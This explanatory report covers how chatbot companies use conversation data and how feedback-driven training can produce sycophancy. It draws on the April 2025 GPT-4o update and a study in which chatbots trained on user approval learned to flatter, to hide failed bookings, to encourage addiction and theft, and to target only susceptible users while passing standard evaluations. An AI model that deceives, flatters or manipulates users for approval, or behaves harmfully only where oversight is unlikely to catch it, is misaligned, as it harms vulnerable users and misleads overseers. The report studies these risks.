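# How AI services use conversation data to shape engagement, and how this can reinforce harmful beliefs

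## What AI services learn from conversations and how they can use it

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language, by text or voice. The best-known chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI, run on large language models, which produce text by predicting the words likely to come next. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 14% use them for companionship or emotional support, according to Pew surveys cited in JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for the Virginia legislature.

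AI companies keep conversations and records of how users react to them. They use this data to fix faults, improve their models, tailor replies to individuals and, in some cases, sell advertising. The data can also lead a service to favour whatever raises engagement, meaning how much people use it. For some users, that may include agreeing with a belief that is harming them.

### What a service records

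Most of the record that AI services keep is the conversation itself. Under its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI collects prompts, files, images, audio and video, plus data from other services that a user connects. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) also covers recordings and transcripts of live voice sessions, and the summaries and "personalised insights" that Gemini generates from past chats.

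Companies also record how people use their services. OpenAI logs the dates and times of use, the features a person opens, the device, a rough location and any feedback on a reply. A company can work out from the times alone how long a session lasted and how soon the user came back. OpenAI also collects "the actions you take", which could include editing a prompt or asking for a second answer, although the company lists neither.

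AI services also infer data from how people use them. To keep adverts away from minors, OpenAI predicts a user's age from signals that include the usual hours of use and the general topics discussed, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Risk scores are also inferred. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its rules, the company keeps the chat for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, as Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains.

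Clicks and searches also reveal a good deal about people, but chats tend to include the reasons, which a service would otherwise have to guess. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conversation that discloses both that someone has HIV and that they contracted it by injecting drugs. It argues that people disclose more in back-and-forth dialogue than in a form or search box. *Chatbot Privacy Is an Oxymoron* (2025), an opinion article in Psychiatric Times, goes further and claims that people tell chatbots things they would never tell another person, though it offers no measurement of this. The difference between searches and chats is large for beliefs. A search for "hidden microphones" could come from a novelist, while a chat may reveal that the user suspects they are being recorded, who they think is responsible, and which relatives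 disagree.

### Five routes from the data back to the user

A hypothetical user, Ruth, sleeps badly and lives below a noisy neighbour. At two in the morning she types, "The man upstairs is recording me through the ceiling. My sister says I'm imagining it. Am I?" The chatbot replies that she should trust her instincts and suggests places to look for microphones. Ruth presses the thumbs-up button. Her message can now affect her or other people in five ways: through training, testing, memory, advertising and transfer to another company.

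Training has the widest reach, because it changes the model that everyone uses. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training alters them. In reinforcement learning from feedback, a developer typically works in four steps:

1. The developer collects reactions to replies. Paid reviewers compare two answers to the same prompt, or ordinary users press thumbs-up and thumbs-down.
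2. It trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those reactions. A common method for comparisons gives each reply a score *r* and sets the probability that a reviewer prefers reply A to reply B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). A lead of one point means that A should win about 73% of the time.
3. The chatbot writes many new replies, and the reward model scores them.
4. An algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring kinds of reply become more likely, usually with a limit on how far the model may move from its starting point.

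The score is the reward signal. Ruth's thumbs-up shows that she liked the answer, but not whether it was right about the ceiling. If users on average rate agreement above correction, the reward model will score agreement higher, and the chatbot will drift towards sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. The best-known case is the ChatGPT update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew.

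Developers can also use chats to train a model to imitate good answers, or to train a separate system to detect abuse, which is one use Anthropic describes for flagged chats. A general permission to "train" on conversations is therefore weak evidence that a company turns thumbs-ups into a reward signal.

Testing can shape a service even if no messages are used for training. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to random groups of users and compares their behaviour. Suppose 100,000 people get the current model and another 100,000 get a candidate. Retention, the share of users who return after a set time, is 41% for the current model and 42% for the candidate after seven days. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference with groups this large, so the company releases the candidate. By this measure, Ruth's return the next night to report a new noise counted in favour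 of whichever version she had, even though a user who slept well after a reassuring answer and didn't come back would have counted against it.

Companies usually weigh several measures before a release, and retention also rises when a product is more useful. OpenAI's advertising principles include "We don't optimize for time spent." Retention is a different measure, so a company could keep that promise and still select models partly by how many users return.

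Memory is a form of personalisation that stores facts or past conversations and feeds them into later replies to the same user. This does not change the model's weights; the chatbot receives the stored text alongside the new question. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the sources can include past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and remembered details can also shape the wording of a web search. A week later Ruth asks why she is so tired. If the stored note reads "upstairs neighbour is recording her", the reply may treat the recording as a fact and offer it as the cause, so that her own suspicion appears to come from a second source.

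The services treat sensitive memories differently. Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from chats to personalise replies when Memory is on. Microsoft says it designed Copilot not to personalise based on health, political affiliation and certain personal attributes, except in an optional health feature. ChatGPT users can view a memory summary, though OpenAI says the summary may omit things. Deleting a ChatGPT chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it.

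AI services can use conversation data to choose the adverts and recommendations that appear beside or after a conversation. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for users on its Free and Go plans. Its system uses the current conversation and advertisers' bids to choose adverts, and can also use past chats and memory if the user has ad personalisation on. Advertisers receive total views and clicks but do not see the chats. OpenAI keeps adverts away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, so none should appear with Ruth's message at two in the morning if the system recognises its subject. Her later question about door cameras might carry one. OpenAI says that "select signals" from past use may inform the choice of advert, but does not say whether a chat too sensitive to carry an advert can still influence a later one. An advert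 for a microphone detector could strengthen Ruth's suspicion even if the chatbot wrote nothing to support it.

Microsoft also uses Copilot history to personalise adverts if the user's settings allow it, and Meta uses conversations with its AI to choose both adverts and posts. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show adverts. Claude carries no adverts, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026).

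A company can also transfer the record to a new owner. OpenAI's policy allows it to disclose personal data to counterparties during a reorganisation or bankruptcy and to pass the data to a successor "along with other assets". This is compatible with its statement that it never sells data to advertisers, because the buyer is acquiring a business. Ruth wrote her message to one company under that company's promises, but the message could end up with another company that has different products and perhaps different reasons for wanting her back. The new owner could then use it through any of the other four routes.

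### What current settings allow

King and colleagues at Stanford examined 28 documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weaker for some developers. Amazon's written policies, for example, did not address training on chats, so the team relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot. Meta's policies provided no clear way to opt out and set no fixed limit on how long it keeps chats.

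The other four companies' own pages give the following terms for personal accounts.

| Service | Training on chats | Normal retention |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| Gemini | On while the "Keep activity" setting is on | 18 months; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Claude | Depends on a setting the user can change | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to five years, de-identified, if the user allows training |
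| Copilot | On unless the user opts out, with exceptions by age and country | 18 months, or until the user deletes the chat |

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained Claude on consumers' chats only if they had opted in. Anthropic now says users "choose to allow" training, but King and colleagues classify the new arrangement as opt-out and group Anthropic with the other companies.

All these periods have exceptions. Google keeps chats for up to three years if human reviewers have read them. These chats are disconnected from the user's account and kept even if the user deletes the originals. Turning off "Keep activity" cuts normal storage to 72 hours. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* exempts from deletion chats that the company has already separated from the user's account and chats it must keep for legal or security reasons. Anthropic says that a user's data remains in models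 it has already trained, so deleting a chat does not remove its data from those models.

User feedback is the exception to opting out that matters most for the reinforcement of beliefs. A person who has opted out of training on ChatGPT can still press thumbs-up, and OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the entire conversation may then be used for training. In the same situation, Google collects the feedback together with the last 24 hours of chats, and Anthropic says it stores the whole related conversation for five years. Pressing thumbs-up therefore both releases the conversation and records the approval that a reward signal needs. Users who rate replies are also self-selected, and Ruth at two in the morning may be more inclined to press the button than someone checking a recipe.

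Microsoft says it strips names, phone numbers, addresses and sensitive personal data from chats before training, and OpenAI says it reduces the personal information in its training sets. These steps protect Ruth's identity, but her approval of the reply would push the model in the same direction with or without her name.

Services can still use people's data in other ways after they opt out of training. Microsoft tells users that they can refuse training and keep personalisation. Google keeps information about how often a person uses Gemini until that person deletes their whole Google account. King and colleagues point out that most people never change a default. OpenAI also labels its training switch "Improve the model for everyone", which makes refusing look a little selfish. The default is the opposite for business customers, whose content OpenAI does not use for training unless they agree.

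Companies differ on whether they train on teenagers' chats. Microsoft excludes signed-in users under 18 from training, and Anthropic does not accept users under 18. At the time of the Stanford study, Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. King and colleagues found no separate rule for teenagers at OpenAI or Meta and inferred that both probably train on teenagers' chats by default.

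### Harmful beliefs and the proof of harm

"Harmful belief" here covers delusions, such as a fixed belief that one is under surveillance; plans for suicide or self-injury and the beliefs behind them; extremist views that justify violence; and false medical beliefs, such as the belief that a diabetic can safely stop taking insulin. A belief doesn't count as harmful just because it is false, since many mistaken beliefs are harmless to the people who hold them.

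No single authority decides what belongs on the list. Clinical evidence settles many medical questions. Ruth's suspicion could be correct, since neighbours do sometimes record each other, so a psychiatrist would ask how she reached her conclusion and whether anything could change her mind. Extremism is the most contested category, because governments disagree about it and some apply the word to their opponents. In practice, companies often use an automated classifier to make the first judgement, based only on the chat.

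A claim that a company's use of conversation data harmed someone has to establish a chain of four links:

1. The company used the data. A privacy policy shows permission; internal records or an admission can show use.
2. That use changed how the service behaved. A comparison of two versions of a model, or of replies with memory on and off, can test this.
3. The changed behaviour altered what the user believed. Ruth suspected her neighbour before she opened the app, so a claim on her behalf would have to show that the replies strengthened or prolonged the suspicion.
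4. Harm followed from the belief. Ruth might stop sleeping altogether, attack the neighbour or give up her home.

A disturbing transcript often provides evidence about only the last two links. A model trained only on paid reviewers' ratings might have flattered Ruth just as much, without any use of her data or other users' data. A company may also select a more agreeable model to raise retention without harming anyone.

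The general evidence is still limited. JCOTS lists sycophancy and prolonging conversations among the design features associated with emotional harm, but finds little scientific support for a causal connection across the population. It reports that the *New York Times* documented more than 50 cases of psychological crisis associated with chatbot use within about a year. Those cases are serious, but the count has no comparison group, and people already in distress may be more likely to use chatbots. JCOTS still recommends legislation, partly because companies hold much of the missing evidence. It found no adequate system of independent safety testing or incident reporting for commercial chatbots.

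## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated chatbot flattered users and agreed with nearly anything they wrote. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced their negative emotions.

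OpenAI published an explanation of what went wrong, and employees later told reporters more. Together, these accounts provide unusually good evidence that OpenAI used its users' reactions and that the chatbot's behaviour changed. They provide weaker evidence of how much of the change came from that data.

### OpenAI's explanation

A week after the release, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how it trains and tests an update. Engineers first train a model to imitate good answers, then apply reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

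For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not explain what the primary signal measures.

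OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI did not report a comparison of the same model trained with and without the thumbs signal, which would separate the effect of feedback from the effects of the other changes.

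The update passed most of its checks. Offline evaluations, in which a company runs a model on prepared prompts before users see it, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test liked it. Some of the experts who test each model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone. None of the pre-launch evaluations tested for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Fortune pointed out that the Model Spec already included an instruction not to flatter users.

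OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from trial users, despite a few people's misgivings. A week later, it described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weaker check than it looked. In such tests, OpenAI examines thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. Engineers had trained the update partly to earn thumbs-ups, so a good result on that measure mostly confirmed that the training had worked. It could not show whether users were approving of bad replies. The expert testers, who judged the replies directly, did notice a problem.

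OpenAI monitored early reactions over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives with every conversation) to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

### How a change in weights can favour flattery

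OpenAI did not disclose how it weighted its signals or what formula it used to combine them. The simplest possibility is a weighted average, and the following example uses invented numbers to show how that could go wrong. A user asks whether to leave a job and start a business. The model could answer candidly that the business has no customers yet, or flatter the user by calling the plan visionary.

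| Reply | Primary signal | User feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Let *w* be the weight on user feedback and 1 − *w* the weight on the primary signal. The totals are:

- Candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
- Flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

Both replies score 0.7 when *w* is one third, and the flattering reply wins at any higher weight. When *w* is 0.2, the candid reply wins with 0.74 against 0.66. If engineers raise *w* to 0.4, the flattering reply wins with 0.72 against 0.68. The primary signal still ranks the two replies correctly, but its weight is now too low to decide the outcome.

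The weight at which user feedback prevails depends on how strongly users prefer flattery. In this example they prefer it by 0.4, while the primary signal scores candour 0.2 higher, so user feedback prevails once it has more than half the weight of the primary signal. Users probably care less about agreement when they ask for a date or a spelling. If they preferred the agreeable answer by only 0.05, user feedback would need a weight above 0.8, more than four times that of the primary signal. The same weights could therefore leave factual answers almost unchanged while making answers about a person's plans, feelings or suspicions more flattering. This might help explain why the update looked good on prepared tests.

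The example can also show how several changes that each look beneficial can add up to a bad one, as OpenAI suggested happened with this update. If *w* rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the candid reply still wins by 0.71 to 0.69. If *w* stays at 0.2 but better memory lets the flattering reply praise the user's past work, raising its user score from 0.9 to 1, the candid reply still wins by 0.74 to 0.68. The flattering reply wins, by 0.72 to 0.71, only when both changes are made, so an engineer who tested each change separately would have approved both.

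This arithmetic shows only that the mechanism is possible; an experiment with simulated user feedback tests it more directly.

### What employees told reporters

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. OpenAI had made many candidate versions of the update, narrowed them to a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, and tested those on users. Four employees said the standout was a version that staff came to call HH. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its own explanation, OpenAI confirmed that users preferred the version but did not mention that they were more likely to return daily.

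HH then went through a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member told the reporters that HH had felt off. The team found it too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate users in over-the-top language, and three employees said that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI's account described only a vague unease among testers. Both accounts could be accurate if the testers raised sycophancy without being asked to look for it. But if the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a specific and correct warning.

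Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track, among other things, how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. He said this was controversial within OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

Other employees told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had relied on user approval since well before April (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*). According to people involved in training GPT-4o, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on a distillation of their choices. Staff called this method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it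 improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers and vote for one. Some staff warned that overusing user preference signals could make the model unsafe. One person who worked on the model described the large gain in daily users as a "'wow' bump".

If these accounts are right, OpenAI added the thumbs signal to a model that users' preferences had already done much to shape. That would help to explain why the rollback only partly worked. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known to staff as GG. This version was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, said had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI stayed with GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

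HH, the withdrawn update, was in general use for only about four days. Altman had begun receiving emails in March, before its release, from people who thought ChatGPT was helping to explain mysteries of the universe, and reports of delusional conversations continued through the summer. The update therefore cannot have caused most of that harm, although the training methods behind several versions of GPT-4o might have.

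### Engagement or a misread signal

Families of users who killed themselves or became delusional have sued OpenAI, accusing it of putting engagement ahead of safety, and states have since brought their own suits. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI said that in the April update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, it wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It also tracks how many people return each day, week or month, which it treats as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

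The evidence about training mostly supports OpenAI. The company and its employees have described two user signals, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and choices between answers, which both measure approval of a particular reply. Neither the company nor its employees have indicated that it rewarded the model for longer sessions or more frequent visits.

The charge is stronger for the choice of which version to release. If the four employees are right, OpenAI's tests had shown that people came back more often with HH, at a time when return rates were an important measure of success. A company that prefers the version with the higher return rate is optimising for engagement in that choice, even if everyone involved sincerely believes that people return because the product is useful.

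For many tasks, such as working on spreadsheets, people who return to ChatGPT have probably found it useful. But *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that flattery from a chatbot can make people depend on it. Dependent users also return, so a count of daily users does not distinguish them from people who find ChatGPT useful.

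OpenAI probably did not intend to make its model flattering. Its rules discouraged flattery, and it withdrew HH within days despite the reported gain in return visits. The withdrawal is imperfect evidence of its motives, since HH was also being publicly ridiculed and the most vocal users hated it. But OpenAI later released a less validating model at some risk to its popularity.

Misreading the signal only partly excuses OpenAI, because staff had warned about overusing user feedback and the Model Behavior team had objected to HH in particular. Most plausibly, OpenAI wanted satisfied users, took their approval and return visits as evidence of satisfaction, and trusted those measures over the people who had examined the replies. It is unclear how much the return figures contributed to the decision. Internal launch records could show whether OpenAI would have released HH if it had pleased users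 without bringing them back more often.

### Changes after the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its pre-launch tests and to block launches over personality or behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and that some AI experts were astonished that OpenAI did not already have one. OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in training, and it later told Schechner and colleagues that it had adjusted its methods to keep user feedback from having too much influence.

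The next model is better evidence than OpenAI's descriptions of its own process. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

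Some users found GPT-5 cold, and within days of its launch OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman declared a "code red". Schechner and colleagues report that his memo called for "better use of user signals", the same kind of data that had contributed to the sycophancy. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing.

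It is unclear how much usage, if any, ChatGPT lost because the model became less flattering. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays that ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. But Google was gaining ground quickly in the same months, and Turley's message also cited the greatest competitive pressure the company had ever seen, so neither the missed target nor the Code Orange establishes that the change drove users away.

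### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Announcing the decision two weeks earlier, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm. People briefed on the decision gave the Wall Street Journal another reason, in an article carried by its partner To Vima: officials had said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain.

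The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people wanted GPT-4o, because by then only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a sub-menu for each new chat. Even so, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that 0.1% could be about 100,000 people. The Journal estimates that it could be hundreds of thousands.

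More than 20,000 people signed petitions, including one for "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT‑4o". Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and helped him repair his relationship with his parents. Other users built their own versions through OpenAI's API, which lets outside software use its models. The retired models remained available there, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

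The protests are some evidence that not every returning user was a victim, though they don't show that GPT-4o was safe. Some people came back because they valued the model's warmth, which seems to have harmed others. In October 2025, Altman similarly described a model that some users really loved and that was causing others harm they didn't want.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Researchers have not agreed on a single score for sycophancy. One test measures whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, while another measures whether it praises a bad plan. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, so rankings of the leading models differ from test to test.

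A recent comparison suggests that the problem has grown. *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more* (Gubailovsky, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a Stanford study of 50 widely cited quirks of language models. The researchers gave the prompts from the original papers to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared from the newer models, which almost never invented references. Three had become stronger, including the tendency to agree with the user.

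*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared models from four years of releases. Whether a model held its position under pressure depended on its generation, and how it did so depended on its developer. The evidence on ChatGPT in everyday use is more anecdotal. Users still complain of flattery. In TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'*, a reporter who tried five ways to provoke it came away with a different impression, but five attempts are too few to settle the matter.

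Thumbs-up ratings are unlikely to be the whole cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer because a user objected. Every version with further training dropped answers for this reason to some extent, and when the user named an alternative, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Further training includes imitation of good answers as well as reward signals, so the result does not isolate the effect of user feedback. The paper also identified a second sycophantic behaviour with a different origin.

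OpenAI observed in 2025 that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases but, as far as it could tell, not in general. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) similarly found that personalisation made models warmer towards users, but that its effect on their willingness to adopt users' beliefs depended on the role the model was playing.

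## An experiment in training a chatbot on user approval

The April 2025 update combined several changes, so the effect of user approval is uncertain in that case. In November 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues isolated that effect in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training chatbots to win approval from simulated users. The chatbots learned to lie, flatter and encourage self-destructive behaviour. In one setting, they did this only to the few users who rewarded it. This study was the first to report that result, and later work has only partly tested it.

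The researchers expected this kind of training to appeal to companies. Users rate replies for free, and a chatbot that pleases them is likely to be used more. Some companion apps, including Chai, were already training on engagement.

### The training loop

The main experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, openly available Meta model that had already been through safety training. Each round of further training had four steps:

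1. The chatbot held one conversation from each of 160 fresh opening prompts.
2. A second language model, with instructions to take the user's point of view, rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, ten of each, and discarded the rest.
4. A training method called KTO adjusted the chatbot's weights, and the next round began with the updated chatbot.

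The researchers trained the chatbot until its ratings stopped rising. They then examined the highest-rated version, which is the one a company would probably release.

KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, and Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced it in 2024. Unlike methods that need a choice between two answers, it can learn from a single answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each rated reply it calculates

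*r* = log(*p*_new / *p*_ref),

where *p*_new is the probability that the chatbot now gives to that reply and *p*_ref is the probability under a fixed reference copy. Training then tries to increase one of two quantities:

- for a thumbs-up reply, σ(β(*r* − *z*))
- for a thumbs-down reply, σ(β(*z* − *r*))

Here σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*) is an S-shaped curve, *z* measures how far the chatbot as a whole has moved from the reference copy, and β controls how soon the curve flattens. Training makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, but the effect weakens once a reply's probability has shifted a long way. The formula does not depend on whether a reply was true or good for the user.

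Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote about 128,000 opening prompts for four settings. In each setting, the researchers gave the simulated users a plausible reason to approve of a bad reply.

| Setting | Opening prompts | Situation | What tends to earn approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 76,800 | A user describes a problem such as gambling, drinking or violence | Support for the harmful urge |
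| Booking-assistance | 12,800 | A user wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails | Silence about the failure |
| Action-advice | 25,600 | A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Encouragement, because users who go ahead have a good experience at first |
| Political-questions | 12,800 | A user asks about a politicised subject | Agreement with the user's view |

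The same Llama model supplied the users' ratings in three of the settings. The researchers found it too unrealistic for action-advice, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini there.

### What the chatbots learned

In the first experiments, the researchers assumed that every user would reward bad replies. Before this training, the Llama model behaved well in most settings, although it tended to agree with users about politics and sometimes gave poor advice about what to do. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme.

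In therapy-talk, the chatbot began to encourage addiction, theft and violence. One simulated user, a pharmacist, was considering selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The chatbot praised the plan, advised her on how to avoid detection and told her, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings."

The booking chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, which worked because users could not see the error message. At other times it questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or asked for more details as if it had not yet tried to book. The action-advice chatbot left out the drawbacks of the harmful choice, and many more users went ahead with it. The political chatbot came to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

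Similar behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion weights, more than three times as many as the Llama model.

The researchers also asked a trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before it replied. The chatbot almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when this meant misreading the user's situation. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" and caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at a reply. A developer who read this reasoning could still mistake a harmful chatbot for a well-meaning one.

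### Why 2% of users is enough

Few people who seek help with an addiction would reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so the researchers repeated the therapy-talk scenario with a mix of two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that supported their harmful urges, while the others preferred sound advice. The chatbot received background notes on each user, like those a memory feature might store. The notes described gameable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

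Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers saw little sign that the effect would fade at even lower percentages. They tested this only in therapy-talk, so it is unclear whether the same would happen in the other three settings.

A hypothetical example can show why training rewards this. Suppose users rate replies from 0 to 1, and 2% of them prefer flattery to honesty.

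| Chatbot's behaviour | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.788 |
| Flatters everyone | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.312 |
| Flatters only the 2% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.802 |

Flattering every user works very badly, and a company that tried it would notice at once. Flattering only the 2% raises average approval by 0.014 compared with honesty, which is the minority's share of users (0.02) multiplied by the extra approval each of them gives (0.7). The gain is smaller when the minority is smaller, but it stays above zero as long as the minority exists.

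The loop in this study trained on the conversations with the most extreme scores. In the example, a flattered user's score of 0.9 outranks every honest conversation at 0.8, so the loop could pick up a gain of 0.014 that another training method could easily miss. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) point out in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* that even an unlikely harmful reply can enter training this way if it scores well among the 160 candidates.

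The chatbot also has to recognise which users belong to the minority. In the example, flattery raises expected approval only if the chance that a user belongs to it is above 5/12, or about 42%. If the minority is 2% of the population, a cue must be more than 35 times as common among its members as among everyone else to raise the chance that high. A note that calls someone gullible could easily be this informative, but a slightly anxious tone probably isn't.

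The researchers tried weaker cues in follow-up tests in which half of the users were gameable:

- When they removed the notes and made the opening messages hard to tell apart, the chatbot struggled to identify gameable users from one message but had no trouble after two.
- When both groups sent identical opening messages, the chatbot had to learn from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.
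- When the only difference in the notes was a favourite colour, the chatbot learned that users who liked red were gameable and users who liked blue were not.

The last test shows that the cue needn't have anything to do with weakness. But an even split makes targeting easier, because a chatbot needs much less evidence to identify someone from half the population than someone from a small minority. These tests do not establish that a chatbot could pick out 2% of users from their tone alone. Memory makes the task easier, since a stored note that Ruth thinks her neighbour is recording her and trusts the chatbot more than she trusts her sister would be a strong cue.

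Selective behaviour is also hard to find by sampling. If a reviewer reads 100 conversations at random, there is about a 13% chance (0.98^100) that none of them involves the 2%. On average the reviewer would see two such conversations, which might look like isolated mistakes. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 on average, but a 2% harm rate could still seem acceptable to someone who did not know that all the harm fell on one group.

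### Remedies and tests that fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. They used public datasets of good and bad replies, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy-talk.

The researchers then had GPT-4o mini judge each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected replies as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best.

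In booking-assistance, filtering made the problem subtler. The chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge often missed this, although the researchers had told it that users could not see errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge caught most of the overt harm, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that got through.

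Even the most harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original model on standard tests, and the chatbot that targeted 2% of users showed no difference at all. The tests checked whether the chatbots altered quiz answers to suit the user, praised a poem more when the user had written it, or produced toxic text. Extra safety training improved some scores without removing the harmful behaviour, which could give a developer false confidence.

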